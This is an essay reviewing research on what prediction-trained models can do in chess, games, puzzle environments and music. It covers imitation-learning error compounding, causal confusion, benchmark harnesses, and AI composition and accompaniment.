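A network that doesn't run a search program might have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. They used puzzles in which the best move works because of a later one, and disrupted the network's activity one square at a time. Disrupting the square where the player would move on the following turn made the network unusually worse at choosing the current move. A probe of the network's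 activity could predict that later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network considers particular future moves rather than only recognising promising positions. The puzzles were chosen because a weaker network couldn't solve them, so the result may not apply to ordinary positions. Leela's network learned from games that the engine played against itself using search, and nobody has shown that a network trained only on people's moves, like Karvonen's, looks ahead in this way.

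### What does a puzzle score show?

Chess puzzles are a popular test for language models because each has a clear right answer. Tang (2026) argues in *Generalization or Memorization?* that high scores on them don't show much understanding. He trained KinGPT, a network with only 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million pairs of a position and its best move, nearly all of them from Lichess puzzles. He then tested it on 300 new puzzles that required finding a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves.

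KinGPT found the right move in 84.6 per cent of the positions. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters and further training on chess games, puzzles and commentary, found it in 27.9 per cent. KinGPT also scored 70.3 per cent on puzzles of 20 types. C1-4B, a model 160 times the size of KinGPT that writes out its reasoning, scored 53.6 per cent on a different sample of such puzzles.

KinGPT can't explain its moves or follow a discussion of chess, so a model's puzzle score is no evidence that it can do either. Tang also concludes that pattern matching largely explains such scores. This is plausible, but a score can't establish it. Nobody has probed KinGPT to see how it finds its moves, and DeepMind's network also learned from pairs of positions and engine judgements.

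A second version of KinGPT, trained on positions from ordinary games between versions of Stockfish, found only 2.2 per cent of the right moves. This failure is better explained by too little data than by puzzles teaching tricks that ordinary games don't. This version had only 54,681 positions to learn from, about 244 times fewer than the version trained on puzzles alone. Its training ran for 25 billion characters, so it must have gone through each position thousands of times, and it probably memorised them. It produced a legal move in just 28.3 per cent of positions. DeepMind's network also learned from positions in ordinary games, and it solved difficult puzzles.

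A model's puzzle score also depends on how the researcher asks the question. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model how many moves away checkmate was raised its score from 26.5 to 71.4 per cent. In Tang's test, the same hint raised the score only from 27.9 to 30.5 per cent. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised it to 58.7 per cent, so a single answer can understate what a model can produce.

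### How well do general language models play?

General models were inconsistent at chess for years. In 2023, Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it the record of a game so far and having it continue the text. He estimated its rating at about 1,750, but it made an illegal move in about 16 per cent of its games. Chat models from the same period played much worse, although some were more capable at most other tasks.

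*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different format that lets a model call up the board and a list of legal moves before it moves. Many of the more than 50 models tested struggled to beat an opponent that moved at random, often because they didn't follow the instructions. Models trained to reason step by step did much better, but even OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, got a rating below 1,000 against an engine. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested models on the rules, tactical patterns, short combinations, who stands better and what a comment on a position means, and found weaknesses in all five areas.

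More recent models are far stronger. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had three models, all on high reasoning settings, play complete games against chess engines. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro has a rating of 2,201 on the Lichess scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2,071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1,822. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points, and it isn't clear that Gemini is stronger than Sol. The ratings are also on a different scale from those in *LLM Chess*.

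Bhaskar and colleagues report how often the first move in a line suggested by these models is a mistake, meaning that it lowers the expected chance of winning by at least 10 per cent. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, this happened 11.0 per cent of the time for Gemini, 13.2 per cent for Sol and 26.4 per cent for Luna. They don't report illegal moves separately, but if they count them as mistakes, as seems likely, the rate of illegal moves can't be higher than these figures. All three models have had extensive post-training and reason at length before they answer, so their improvement is weak evidence of what prediction can do alone.

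### Queen

The main subject of that paper is Queen, a model that plays chess and explains its moves in English. Its rating is 2,697, close to the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster on the same scale. Queen joins a small general language model to the network from Leela Chess Zero, which examines the position. Extra connections let the language model use Leela's internal activity while it writes.

Queen first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, and about what it would look like several moves later. It then learned the form of an explanation from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol. Finally, it went through seven rounds of further training. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another model combined those analyses into one explanation, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish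 corrected or discarded bad moves along the way. The seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that removing Leela's network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2,697 to 514. That comparison is wrong because the version rated 514 never went through the seven rounds. It should be compared with the complete model at the same stage, which was rated 1,782.

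The lowest rating the method can give seems to be 514, so even that difference isn't a real measurement. C1-4B also got 514, by losing all 32 of its games, and a player who loses every game could be any amount weaker than its opponents. A version of Queen that kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board got 514 too, so the strong chess network was no use to the language model until the model had learned to read it.

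The scores on tactical puzzles are more informative, because they aren't all at the bottom of the scale. At the same early stage, the complete model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 per cent of puzzles. Without Leela's network the figure was 9.7 per cent, even though the language model received a full list of the pieces and their squares and went through the same questions. Without the questions it was 1.3 per cent. Leela's network had already learned which features of a position matter, and a small language model couldn't learn this from the same course of training, even with every piece's position.

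In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time, so it doesn't simply put Leela's choices into words. The language model also loses some of the playing strength of Leela's network, which has a rating of 2,987 on its own.

Queen's explanations are much weaker than its play. It beats GPT-5.6-Sol by more than 600 points, but its explanations scored lower when Sol graded how accurately they used chess ideas such as forks and pins. On a scale from 1 to 5, Queen got 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for Sol itself. The grades may be biased because Sol was also grading its own explanations, and no human player checked the grades. But Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

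## What changes when a predictor has to act?

During training, a chess network predicts each move from the earlier moves that people played. When it plays a game, half of the earlier moves are its own, and a bad one can lead to positions that the recorded players never reached. The same happens when a model continues a melody or takes part in a conversation. Even a model that predicts the recorded games very well can have problems as a result.

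### How errors compound

A network that learned to steer a car from recordings of a good driver might pick the wrong action 1 per cent of the time on the driver's own routes. If mistakes had no lasting effects, we would expect about one bad step in a drive of 100 steps. But the driver never left the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it. In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step is bad too.

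*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the arithmetic. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a task with $T$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

With a 1 per cent error rate, this is about 0.5 for a task of 10 steps, 2 for 20 steps and 37 for 100 steps. Doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples this figure.

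Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the total penalty over $T$ steps for an imitator with error rate $\varepsilon$ exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

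Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The network drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action he would have taken (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The network then retrains on the old recordings and the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

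The bound on extra bad steps is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always recover within three steps, $u$ would be about 3 and the bound would fall from 100 bad steps to about 3. The error rate $\varepsilon$ now refers to situations that the network itself reaches, where 1 per cent may be harder to achieve. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

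Imitators can sometimes avoid quadratic growth even without an expert to ask. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitators that minimise the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and use the same parameters at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent that behaviour, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But people vary in what they do, and the paper shows that quadratic growth can still occur with such experts unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

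These results count against a popular argument that a model producing one token at a time must eventually go wrong because small errors multiply. The argument assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects itself. Even on those assumptions, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to 693 steps.

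Real models can do worse than this, because their error rate can rise. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. More errors made the models less accurate at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

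Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text as it has gone so far. A page of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. Karvonen's chess network seems to have behaved similarly when it played badly after 20 random moves. Models that reason step by step before answering did not show the effect.

### The prize and the frog

The other problem would remain even if a model predicted its training data perfectly. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A network learns from records of which box he opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what he knew. If the prize is in each box equally often, the network correctly learns that he opens each box half the time and that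 he always finds the prize.

Now the network has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then predicts what it will find, using what it learned from the expert:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{1 opened})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

The network now assigns a probability of one to finding a prize, although its real chance is one half. The expert's choice was good evidence because the location of the prize caused it, which isn't true of the network's choice. To get the right answer of one half, the network would have to treat its own action as an intervention, which means not counting its choice of box as evidence about where the prize is.

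A second example shows how this can stop a system from learning from experience. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator treats its own choices as if the expert had made them. Each time it picks a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, rather than any particular other one, by six (0.6/0.1). A loss divides those odds by only three (0.75/0.25). So picking a machine and losing doubles the odds the imitator gives to that machine being the best.

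Ortega and colleagues ran this for 20 rounds at a time. In one run, the imitator chose the same machine 19 times, although that machine wasn't the best and paid out only five times. The imitator settled on the best machine in only one of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models can make the same mistake with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model then continues the text as if Maxwell had written the paper.

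Ortega and colleagues expect this to have little effect when the model's other input already reveals what the expert knew. In chess, both players can see the whole position, so a move adds little information about it. The problem should be worse in poker, where a player's bet depends on cards that the records may not show, and in conversation, where people know things they haven't said.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the network act on its own choices while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what he would have done. This resembles DAgger, except that even a network that predicts the expert perfectly still needs the corrections, while DAgger becomes less useful as prediction improves. In 2021 they considered it an open problem to learn this from recordings alone.

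### An agent or an imitation of one?

People disagree about whether prediction training can produce agency. Some think it can, because predicting people well requires working out what they want and how they choose. Andreas found evidence that models do some of this. A model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can also play them, and on this view agency requires nothing more.

A second view is that the result only simulates agency. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as playing a mixture of characters, each weighted by how well it fits the text so far. The goals belong to the characters, and if the text changes, the model can play one with the opposite goals just as well.

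A third view is that agency comes from post-training, when the model's rewards depend on what its outputs lead to. Prediction training doesn't reward a model for the effects of its outputs, so the model gains nothing by steering the text towards something easier to predict. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes learning from feedback in its definition of an agent.

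Calling a system a simulation doesn't settle whether it can act. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated chess player can beat you, because its moves are real moves. If it also changes its plan after an unexpected reply, it does much of what an agent does. The more important question is whether it chooses its moves for the effects they will have when it plays them.

A small card game from Douglas and colleagues shows that a perfect predictor may not choose the best actions. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the next two cards are. Every other sequence loses. A model learns from the games of players who chose at random, and then has to play as the winners did.

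One eighth of the recorded games were wins that began with a diamond, and one quarter were wins that began with a heart. Twice as many winners had therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win every time, because every winner who started with a diamond did that. It starts with a diamond less often because other players followed one up badly, even though it would always follow one up correctly itself.

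Retraining the model on its own winning games reduces the problem. Each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 50% | 38% |
| Model imitating their winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

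Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible play in the limit and removes the two-box error. In their experiments with small transformers on simple games, both problems shrank. This partly supports the third view, since feedback taught the model to predict the results of its own actions correctly, which the imitator could not do. But the retraining still worked by prediction, and the important change was that the records now contained the model's own actions and their results.

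### Do rewards add abilities or select them?

In the card game, retraining made an existing way of playing more common. Random players had already chosen three diamonds in one game out of eight. If that sequence had never appeared, retraining would have had nothing to reinforce, and some of Qu's models had this problem.

Reinforcement learning, or training on rewards for success, often seems to work this way in language models too, since Yue and colleagues' base models often caught up with the reward-trained models when given enough attempts. The best evidence against this is still that Yuan and colleagues' models learned a new combination of operations from rewards.

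Selection can still make a large difference in practice. Suppose winning a game takes ten good choices in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,000 games. A version that gets all ten right every time may not have learned any new kind of move, but it is clearly more skilled. The difference is especially important for agency, because an agent usually can't replay the game 1,000 times to get one win.

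Sinha and colleagues tested models on a version of the running-total task with all the words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle four words when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100. Reward training taught R1 to reason at length, but R1 was also allowed to write out its working, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training.

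### Negotiating and bluffing

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nobody has to keep a promise. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes the program.

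Cicero's language model learned to write messages from records of people's games, but a separate planner chose the moves. The planner predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation, and looked for moves that would do well if those predictions were right. It passed the plan to the language model, which wrote messages to fit it. Other software then filtered out messages that made no sense or would reveal too much.

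Meta had a good reason not to let an imitator choose the moves. Suppose an opponent writes that he is glad the imitator agreed to move its army out of Paris, when it agreed to nothing. In the recorded games, players mostly wrote such messages after a real agreement, so the imitator might move its army out anyway. Like the network with the two boxes, it would infer an agreement because there usually was one in the records, although there was none in this game.

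Cicero therefore shows that a prediction-trained model can negotiate well when a planner guides it, but not that the model could have pursued the goal without one. Cicero's broken promises are also hard to interpret as lies by the language model, because each message fitted the plan at the time and the planner could change the plan before the moves were due.

General language models now play games of deception without a planner built for the purpose. In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to their Game Arena in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the Arena's rankings. The rankings compare models only with one another,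 and a model might do well at Werewolf because the other models are easy to fool, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against people. The Gemini models have also had extensive post-training, so prediction alone may not explain their performance.

### Games that nobody has explained

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, to test whether a system can work out what to do in a new environment. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to try actions, see what changes, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments.

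The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions, up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took ten gets 1 per cent for that level, so trying everything is a poor strategy. The human benchmark at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players. That is a demanding standard, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

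Scores rose quickly over the next six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the July results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September ones. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that calls the model, carries out its actions and returns the results.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | Standard | 0.37% |
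| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

OpenAI had noticed in July that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, and its oldest moves disappeared as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol may have been like the network with the two boxes, which received the expert's actions but not the reasons for them.

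For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than how long it reasoned. It scored 96.7 per cent with the memory features on and reasoning off, but 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as many reports did, because they used different harnesses.

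A harness can also contain the skill that the test is supposed to measure. With software that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That distinction seems right, because a person playing the games also remembers why she made her last move, and we still credit her with the skill. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

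Astra's way of playing also looks like agency in the sense used here. With the memory features and at maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs to navigate a maze, predict how patrols would move, and check its predictions against what happened. So it chose actions for their expected effects and had a way of noticing when the actual effects differed.

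The source of this ability is less clear. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 with rewards on similar puzzles, since the format was public by then, but Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one with a less familiar combination of rules. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular type of game.

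ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also pause until the player moves, whereas an accompanist has to keep up with the singer. Astra, like the other models in the table, has had post-training, so its score doesn't measure what prediction alone can do. Running its base model on the same games with the same memory features would be a fairer test of that.

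## Can such models compose, hear and play music?

Music models now compose well enough to fool many listeners, even though their hearing is uneven. Those that learned only by prediction are poor accompanists. An accompanist has to choose a chord before the singer reaches the next note, while a composer can spend a week on eight bars.

### How sound becomes tokens

A model can learn music from notes or from sound. Notes are easy to arrange in a sequence, because each one has a pitch, a starting time and a length. Sound is harder, since a recording contains tens of thousands of measurements per second. Early networks predicted these measurements one at a time, which was very slow.

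Current systems compress the sound first. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) uses Meta's MusicGen, an open model from 2023, as its example. A separate network called a codec divides each second of sound into 50 frames and represents each frame by four tokens, each chosen from its own list of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token corrects some of the error that remains. Ordinary numbers can be represented the same way. If the first list held multiples of 10, the second whole numbers and the third tenths, 47.3 would become 50, then −3, then 0.3.

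One second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes 6,000. A transformer learns to predict these tokens much as a language model predicts words. To save time, MusicGen produces one token of each of the four kinds at every step. Each kind runs one frame behind the previous one, so the model can use the rough version of a frame when it predicts the corrections. This reduces the clip to 1,503 steps.

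None of these tokens means "C sharp" or "violin", so the model has to find the notes, chords and beats for itself.

Many current generators use diffusion or flow matching instead of next-token prediction. In diffusion, engineers add random noise to compressed recordings and train a network to estimate the noise. To generate music, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, so the whole clip takes shape together rather than from beginning to end. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns which way to move from noise towards music. Hybrid systems use a token model to plan the tune, lyrics or structure, and a diffusion model to turn the plan into sound. Developers also increasingly post-train generators on listeners' preferences.

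Modrzejewski and colleagues know of only one comparison of these approaches that kept the data and the network's design the same, and it found no overall winner. So next-token prediction doesn't seem specially suited to composing. But diffusion models also learn passively from recordings, so their success still counts against the idea that a composer must have lived and acted in the world. The commercial services Suno and Udio are closed systems, so we can't tell from their songs what next-token prediction achieves alone.

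### Can listeners tell?

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, tested songs that people had made with Suno and shared on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. They paired these with songs by independent artists and asked listeners which, if either, came from AI. Of the 308 people whose answers they analysed, about half had little or no experience of playing an instrument, and two thirds had no formal musical education.

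Listeners picked one song as the AI one in 57 per cent of answers. When the pair was random, drawn from pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal, 53 per cent of these picks were right, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs were very similar, 66 per cent were right, rising to 75 per cent for similar songs with lyrics. This makes sense, because the oddities of an artificial voice are hard to notice when comparing a metal song with a pop song. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as people who had barely played.

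The random pairs came from only five AI songs and five human ones, so the 53 per cent may depend on those ten songs. The people who posted the AI songs presumably also chose ones they liked. Still, the test suggests that casual listeners often can't tell AI songs from human ones, while experienced players often can if the comparison is fair.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) makes the stronger claim that experts can't distinguish its model's music from Beethoven's. Twenty people with at least 11 years of musical education compared a piece by Beethoven with an imitation by the model. Nine identified the Beethoven as human, nine chose the imitation, and two were unsure. This sample is far too small to support the claim. If such experts could tell the two apart 65 per cent of the time, a group of 18 would still get nine or fewer right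 about one time in seven. The test also used only one pair of pieces, a weakness of the EMI tests too.

In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared songs in pairs and judged which sounded more real. Several generators ranked above the human songs. Udio's songs in the new collection scored 1,093 on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, and its songs from an earlier collection scored 887, which means listeners would choose the newer song about 77 per cent of the time. Because a song can sound real and still be dull, asking separate questions about its qualities is a better way to find out what a generator does well. For *YuE2* (2026), 62 annotators with conservatory training or a background in audio research answered such questions about musicality, vocals, accompaniment, audio quality and fit to the prompt.

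Some AI songs are also popular. The Velvet Sundown, a project that releases only AI music, has millions of streams. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, which a song can do with a few thousand sales. These results reflect demand and marketing as well as composition, and buyers aren't comparing songs in a blind test. A person also writes the prompt and often the lyrics, then generates several versions and releases the best. A hit therefore shows that someone can make a popular song with a generator, but it doesn't show that the generator could have chosen that version itself.

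A human composer exercises agency when she tries a phrase, listens and changes it if it doesn't have the effect she wanted. A generator can produce a convincing song without doing this, though the person using it may do it instead. A fairer test would release the first version of every song, with no human selection.

### Do the models hear?

A network that predicts recorded sound well might have learned to pick out chords and beats, as Othello-GPT learned to track discs. In 2021, Castellon, Donahue and Liang studied Jukebox, which OpenAI had trained to predict compressed sound. They trained classifiers to recognise properties of a recording, including its key, from Jukebox's internal activity. On average, these did better than classifiers trained on the activity of networks built to label music. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024), Wei, Freeman and colleagues made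 synthetic clips that varied one property at a time. Using probes, they could read tempo, notes, scales, chords and chord progressions from the activity of Jukebox and MusicGen, though accuracy depended on the model's size and the layer examined.

These results suggest that prediction can produce some musical perception, but they are less impressive than the Othello results. The colour of an Othello disc is hard to work out from a list of moves, while the frequencies in a recording reveal much of a chord directly. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an intervention like the ones on Othello-GPT, by changing the network's representation of a chord and checking whether the melody that follows changes to fit.

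Models that answer questions about recordings are easier to test, because a researcher can take the recording away. Zang and colleagues did this in 2025 with MuChoMusic, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Language models that received only the text got up to 56 per cent right, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. That score matched or beat those of most models that received the audio. The audio models still scored above chance when the researchers replaced the recordings with random noise.

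Many of the questions must have been guessable from the text. If a question mentions flamenco and the options are a guitar and three unlikely instruments, a model can choose the guitar without listening. Zang and colleagues then wrote wrong answers that were harder to rule out from the text. The text-only models now did no better than chance, and replacing the audio with noise now greatly lowered the audio models' scores. So the audio models could use sound, but the original questions often didn't require it.

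*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) applies similar controls to models that judge AI-generated music. One control replaces the clip with another made from the same prompt. A judge that relies on the prompt should give the same score as before, while one that uses the audio should give a score that follows experts' ratings of the new clip. This is a stricter test than removing the sound, because a judge might detect that a recording is missing without being able to tell good music from bad.

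A system must take in a particular recording somehow to describe it, so perception is part of having a musical ear. High scores without audio therefore don't show that a system can have one without perception. Whether someone could learn to write music without hearing any is a separate question.

### Music from a text-only model

In *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music*, Shin and Kaneko (2025) asked GPT-4 to write 16,250 pieces as lists of notes, giving each note's pitch, length, loudness and starting time. The prompts combined 13 genres with 25 styles. Every piece had eight bars of melody, chords, bass and drums, all at the same tempo.

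The researchers then trained a small network on these pieces alone and had it identify the genres of existing music. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.08 for chance and 0.78 for the best network trained on real music. It could beat chance only if GPT-4's pieces in different genres differed in some of the ways that real ones do. GPT-4 itself scored just 0.15 when naming the genre of existing pieces.

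GPT-4 therefore seemed better at writing in a genre than at recognising one. Comparing it with the small network isn't quite fair, though, because the network learned from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 had to classify each piece from a long list of numbers.

The result counts against the claim that a system must hear music to learn anything about how to write it. GPT-4 learned from text by people who had heard music, but didn't need to hear any itself. But writing eight bars that a classifier can sort takes much less skill than writing a good composition, so the result doesn't refute the claim that a system must hear music to compose well. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might do much better.

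### Why recorded duets are not enough

An accompanist who improvises chords under an unfamiliar tune has to play each chord at the same moment as the note it supports. If $x_t$ is the melody note at step $t$ and $y_t$ the chord, a model that plays live can use only

$$p(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

At 120 beats a minute, a sixteenth-note step lasts an eighth of a second, so the model must anticipate the next note, as human listeners do.

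Training a network to estimate these probabilities from recorded songs is easy, but the chords in finished songs already fit, so the recordings contain almost no examples of someone playing a wrong chord and recovering. When the model plays live, its first chord often clashes with the melody, and the errors can then compound, as they do for a driving network that leaves the road. A problem like the one with the two boxes may also arise. Whoever wrote the recorded chords usually knew the whole tune, so each chord is a clue to how the tune continues. The model's own chord is only a guess, but the model may treat it as the same kind of clue.

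Delay makes live accompaniment even harder. In *Real-Time Language Model Jamming*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an accompanist only by prediction and focused on making it fast. When the connection allowed, updating the accompaniment more often from the player's latest notes brought its quality closer to that of a version with no time pressure. An accompanist therefore needs to perceive what its partner plays without falling behind. But faster updates don't teach it to recover from mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that training still doesn't match live playing.

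### ReaLchords

Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, tried to teach a model to recover from its mistakes. They began with a transformer trained by prediction on 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords from popular songs. They then had it accompany melodies from this set, continuing from its own earlier chords, and trained it further on the results.

Two kinds of network supplied the reward, without human ratings. Both had learned to distinguish melodies with their own chords from melodies with chords from another song. One compressed the melody and chords separately and measured how well they matched overall. The other processed them together and was more sensitive to timing.

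The accompanist also had a teacher, a second prediction-trained model that could see the whole melody, including the part still to come. If the tune is about to land on B, the teacher gives a low probability to F major, which doesn't contain B. The accompanist can't see the B, but over many melodies it learns which chords are likely to suit whatever comes next. Its training maximises the average of

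$$R(x,y)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\phi)$$

where $R$ is the reward for playing chords $y$ with melody $x$, $D$ measures how far the accompanist's probabilities $\pi$ are from the teacher's $\phi$, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference matters. The teacher judges chords in situations that the accompanist itself has reached, so it plays much the same role as the expert in DAgger.

The researchers measured how much of the time the melody note belonged to the chord:

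| Chords from | Melody note in the chord |
|---|---|
| Prediction training only | 37% |
| Prediction training, then the teacher | 46% |
| ReaLchords | 48% |
| ReaLchords with added rewards for short passages | 54% |
| The teacher, which sees the whole melody | 64% |
| The original songs | 71% |

The best version closed about half the gap between the prediction-only model and the original songs. Each note of a major scale belongs to three of that key's seven basic chords, so picking among those chords at random would match 43 per cent of the notes in a tune that stayed in the key. The prediction-only model matched only 37 per cent, so it was probably often in the wrong key or silent.

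It had still learned a good deal about harmony. When the researchers supplied eight beats of correct chords first, it did about as well as the others. But when it had to start on its own, or when they suddenly moved the melody up by six semitones, it didn't recover, while ReaLchords did. ReaLchords also often waited before playing its first chord, as human improvisers do with a stranger.

Ten musicians made 192 comparisons of eight-second clips. They preferred every version with further training to the prediction-only model, and both full versions to the one trained with only the teacher. The teacher alone accounted for much of the improvement. It had also learned by prediction, so the original accompanist had partly lacked correction of its own mistakes by a model that had access to the upcoming music.

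In *ReaLJam*, Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues (2025) later had six experienced musicians play live with the models and compare 45-second performances. Four preferred ReaLchords to the prediction-only model on all four questions, which covered musical interest, adaptation, control and enjoyment. One was evenly divided, and one slightly favoured the prediction-only model. The prediction-only model usually began well, then produced erratic chords and long silences. It was also the only model that always ran without committing to chords in advance, because committing made its playing even less steady. Training was therefore not the only difference between the two performances.

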